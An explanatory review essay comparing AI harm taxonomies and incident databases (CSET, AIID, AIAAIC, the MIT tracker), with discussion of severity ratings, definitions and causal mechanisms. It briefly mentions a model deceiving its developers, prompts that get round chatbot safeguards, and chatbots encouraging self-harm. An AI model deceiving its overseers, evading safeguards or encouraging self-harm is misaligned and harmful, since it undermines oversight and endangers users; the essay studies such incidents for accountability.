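CSET's annotators could classify only events in the AI Incident Database, and they classified only some of those. Hoffmann and Frase acknowledged weaknesses in the database. In March 2023, more than 99% of its reports were in English, so it probably undercounts incidents in much of the world. It also over-represents harms that make the news. The reports contain little technical detail and probably miss many failures that happened before release. Hoffmann adds that the press follows current debates. Misuse of generative AI therefore probably gets more coverage than, say, scheduling software that makes workers' hours unpredictable.

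Thin reporting is a problem beyond the AIID. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* drew on three databases, and in 112 of its 1,331 incidents the reports did not support one of its two harm codes.

A rising number of incidents is also hard to interpret because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, it depends on how readily people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. They propose asking a narrow question and estimating harm and exposure separately. In their example, they asked how many conversations with US users involved a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching AIID entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But the estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries summarised many cases. Neither increase shows that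 chatbots became more dangerous, since many more people may have been using them.

The other gap was coverage, since CSET had classified 214 of more than 750 incidents by 2024 and had not chosen them at random. Paeth and colleagues reply that the framework was meant more to illustrate what annotation could do than to solve the database's annotation problems. That is fair for a demonstration, but the percentages in CSET's charts still can't be applied to the whole database. Hoffmann drew a random sample for her 2025 study, which corrects for CSET's selection but not for the press's choice of which incidents to report.

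Hoffmann's preferred remedy is mandatory reporting that includes detailed information about the AI system involved. Existing laws fall short of this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents but doesn't require authorities to pool or publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers and doesn't require public disclosure either. Paeth and colleagues warn that even a stronger law would leave gaps, because companies can lose records and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI.

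### Problems with the definitions

Hoffmann and Frase define tangible harm as "material in nature, and therefore observable, verifiable, and definitive". The "therefore" is questionable, because some harms are easy to verify without being material. This objection comes from comparing the definition with real cases, not from a published critique. Hoffmann counts at least eleven AIID incidents in which faulty facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest. Police records can verify an arrest, but losing one's liberty is not an injury, a financial loss or physical damage, so the taxonomy treats it as an intangible harm to rights. Conversely, a shortened life is material, but in the kidney formula case it may be impossible to say whose life was shortened.

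Only tangible harm gets a level, so CSET's data can't distinguish wrongful arrests from cases where there was only a risk of one. Hoffmann and Frase's division between tangible and intangible harm is still useful in practice because it separates harms that annotators mostly agree on, such as deaths, from those they often dispute.

The term "AI harm" can also mislead, because it includes events that caused no harm. Hoffmann notes that most of the attacks on AI systems in the AIID took place in experiments and did no real-world harm. In one, researchers showed that they could make a Tesla veer into oncoming traffic. CSET could count this as an AI harm, at the level of a harm issue. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, and the EU's definition of a "serious incident" also leaves out near misses. But some events are worth recording before anyone gets hurt. *Open Problems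 in AI Incident Governance* notes that California requires developers to report certain cases of a model deceiving them, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), which presents AIAAIC's own taxonomy, gives a simple rule for separating actual from potential harm of every kind. Annotators mark a harm as "actual" if the sources explicitly state that it occurred, and "potential" if they suggest it is reasonably likely. This should make answers more consistent, though it relies heavily on how a journalist worded the story.

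CSET's taxonomy still has no separate categories for privacy and psychological harm, though Hoffmann and Frase said that future editions might add them. Other categories cover some of this harm. The cost of medical treatment for distress is a financial loss, and an annotator could record a privacy breach as a rights violation. But a researcher can't search for either type directly. In the 2026 edition of their AIID guide, however, Atherton and McGregor count psychological and reputational injury as real-world harm, and they list privacy among the interests that editors can tag as harmed.

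### The Boeing 737 Max

The two 737 Max crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Hoffmann and Frase cite them as one of the best-known cases of tangible harm involving an "algorithmic system". That system, flight-control software called MCAS, automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In both crashes the sensor reading was wrong.

Hoffmann and Frase do not test this case against their taxonomy, but it seems clearly to fall outside it. The crashes harmed identifiable people and are directly linked to the software's behaviour. However, MCAS followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data, so, like the kidney formula, it does not meet the taxonomy's definition of AI.

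Hoffmann and Frase are technically consistent. They cite the crashes while describing the framework, which lets its users define AI, and they call the software "algorithmic" rather than AI. They could also argue that a scheme for AI harm has to exclude ordinary software somewhere. That is reasonable for studying machine learning, but it works poorly for studying automated decisions, because people suffer the same harm whether or not the software counts as AI.

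The line is also hard to apply consistently. One of Hoffmann's examples of AI failure in 2025 is an Arkansas algorithm that used a health questionnaire to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Errors in the algorithm led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Hoffmann doesn't say whether it learned from data. If it used fixed rules, it would not have counted as AI under the 2023 taxonomy.

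Other schemes cover a broader range of systems. AIAAIC covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. Under the AIID's current guide, an AI system can include rules, sensors and mechanical parts if a capability such as prediction or classification plays a meaningful role.

### Severity and the MIT tracker

CSET stopped annotating incidents in 2024 without adding severity or spread to the taxonomy. It took up severity again in a 2025 proposal for mandatory incident reports. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the proposal also covers how often a harm occurs and whether it can be remedied.

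The closest thing to the promised extension came from outside CSET. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to classify every incident in the AIID and rate its severity. The MIT AI Incident Tracker now runs on this tool. The tool began with ten categories based on CSET's work. Five correspond to CSET's tangible harms: injury to people, loss of money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five cover malicious or toxic content, unequal treatment, violations of rights, threats to democratic norms, and breaches of privacy.

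In the version Mylius described, the model first summarised the incident and identified the reported harms. It then rated their severity in a separate request, using only that structured information, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The tool also stored a short justification for each decision so that people could trace mistakes.

The current scale, described on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page, adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each of the 13 categories has five levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". Mylius warned against treating a level in one category as equal to the same level in another. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm in that category, so the number of "Negligible" ratings can't be used as a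 count of minor harms.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents, far more than CSET did. However, Mylius's spot checks in 2025 suggested that its severity ratings might differ from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) later reported a more formal test. Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then resolved their differences to reach a consensus. The researchers compared eight language models' classifications with that consensus. On severity, several models agreed with it at least as well as the reviewers had initially agreed with each other.

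That standard was low, because the reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The comparison was also uneven, because the models were judged against answers settled after discussion, while the reviewers were judged against each other before that discussion. Each incident received ten severity ratings, so the pilot apparently left out the three newer categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study. The low agreement among reviewers suggests that CSET was right to be cautious about severity.

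Other researchers are already using ratings of this kind. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data on 1,498 incidents, apparently exported from the tracker. The data includes separate severity ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. It also has fields for the number of people involved, which is a start on measuring spread.

### Harm that never becomes an incident

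Better severity ratings do not help with harm that no incident report captures. The MIT scale leaves out harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page, only one incident is rated above negligible for direct environmental damage. This is weak evidence that AI does little environmental damage, because the effects of AI's energy use, according to Hoffmann, rarely appear as separate incidents. Hoffmann says the same about the effects of relying too much on AI in education.

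Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed, even if the effect on society was serious. In 2024 the AIID's policy was to include such cases. Its 2026 guide appears stricter, since it classifies studies of a general pattern as "issues" unless they identify specific events.

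Long-running harms cause a different problem because they may have no clear start or end, as with the Dutch benefits scandal, or may keep changing, as disinformation campaigns can. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to date an ongoing episode from when harm first occurred. Editors may also keep one record for a whole campaign and separate records for well-documented events within it. This makes the events easier to find, but anyone counting incidents has to avoid counting the same harm twice.

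### How the harm came about

CSET's taxonomy has no category for how a harm came about, a gap that Hoffmann's October 2025 report addresses. She looked for recurring patterns in the more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated, and identified six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images |
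| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Hateful imitations of celebrities' voices |
| Attack | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased | Wrongful arrests after false face matches |
| Failure of human oversight | People do not catch or overrule the system's mistakes | Cancelled UK visas |
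| Integration harm | A working system does harm in the setting where it is used | Unpredictable shifts at Starbucks |

The visa case shows what the mechanisms add. A testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had taken English tests for others. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have alerted the staff who checked its results. They still ruled more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas on that basis. CSET's harm categories could record what the test-takers lost, but not that the human check had failed as well as the software.

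Hoffmann then applied the mechanisms to 200 randomly chosen AIID incidents, because the original sample was not random and the database had grown by more than half since 2023. AI failure played a part in 89 of them. In another 48, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. That distinction determines whether prevention should focus on the user or the developer.

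Because the sample was random, these figures represent the AIID better than CSET's earlier charts do. But Hoffmann presents the results as her own analysis and doesn't report a second annotator or an agreement rate. She also treated borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, which may partly explain why she found that most incidents were unintentional.

The mix of causes may also be changing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share caused intentionally rose. Changes in press coverage could explain part of this.

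Goals, Methods, and Failures handles missing evidence differently. Its annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", save the relevant passage from the report, and explain their reasoning, so someone can upgrade a "potential" cause when better evidence appears. This scheme had covered only 188 incidents by 2024, and it is less useful when nothing technical went wrong, as in many deepfake cases. Hoffmann's mechanisms cover those cases but give less technical detail.

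### Did the framework become a shared base?

Hoffmann and Frase wanted other organisations to build on the framework so that researchers could combine their data. The main definitions still differ:

| Scheme | Unrealised harm | Role of the system | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET taxonomy | Included | Directly linked to the harm | No category |
| OECD definition | Separate "hazards" | Leads to the harm directly or indirectly | Covered, according to Abercrombie and colleagues |
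| AIAAIC taxonomy | Included and marked "potential" | Its use results in the harm | Own category |
| AIID guide (2026) | Near harm included; other potential harm filed as "issues" | Harm probably would not have occurred in much the same way without it | Included |

AIAAIC began work on its own taxonomy in June 2023, a month before CSET published the framework. Its volunteers reviewed CSET's scheme but produced a separate one, with nine types of harm and 69 subcategories. Abercrombie and colleagues consider CSET's scheme one of the closest to theirs, but say it lacks categories for psychological harm, reputational harm and loss of autonomy. They also say that AIAAIC and the AIID still produce inconsistent results because they define harm differently. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes another common format, with fields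 for causes and severity.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has never adopted a single taxonomy. Its *List of taxonomies* includes CSET's, MIT's, and one called Goals, Methods, and Failures, and each taxonomy is the responsibility of its contributors. Under the *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), editors prefer new taxonomies whose makers will maintain them and keep applying them to new incidents. CSET's taxonomy would now do poorly on the second criterion.

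*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* argues that having several taxonomies can be useful, because one can describe causes while another describes harms. Conflicting definitions are a bigger problem, because legal definitions determine what companies must report. The argument therefore only partly supports CSET's scheme, which both classifies harm and defines what counts as AI harm. The review also states that no taxonomy has been applied to the full AIID. This is true of CSET's taxonomy, but it seems to conflict with Mylius's account of applying MIT's risk taxonomies to the whole database.

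CSET's ideas have spread further than its full method. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a survey, presents the four-element test as a structured way to classify AI harm. The MIT tracker is the most substantial reuse, but it seems to use the harm categories without the test. Mylius describes rating incidents that the AIID had already accepted, without separately checking whether they met CSET's definition. The kidney formula could therefore receive a severity rating in the tracker, though CSET does not count it as an AI harm. To combine the two datasets, a researcher would first have to apply CSET's test to the incidents that only the tracker has classified.
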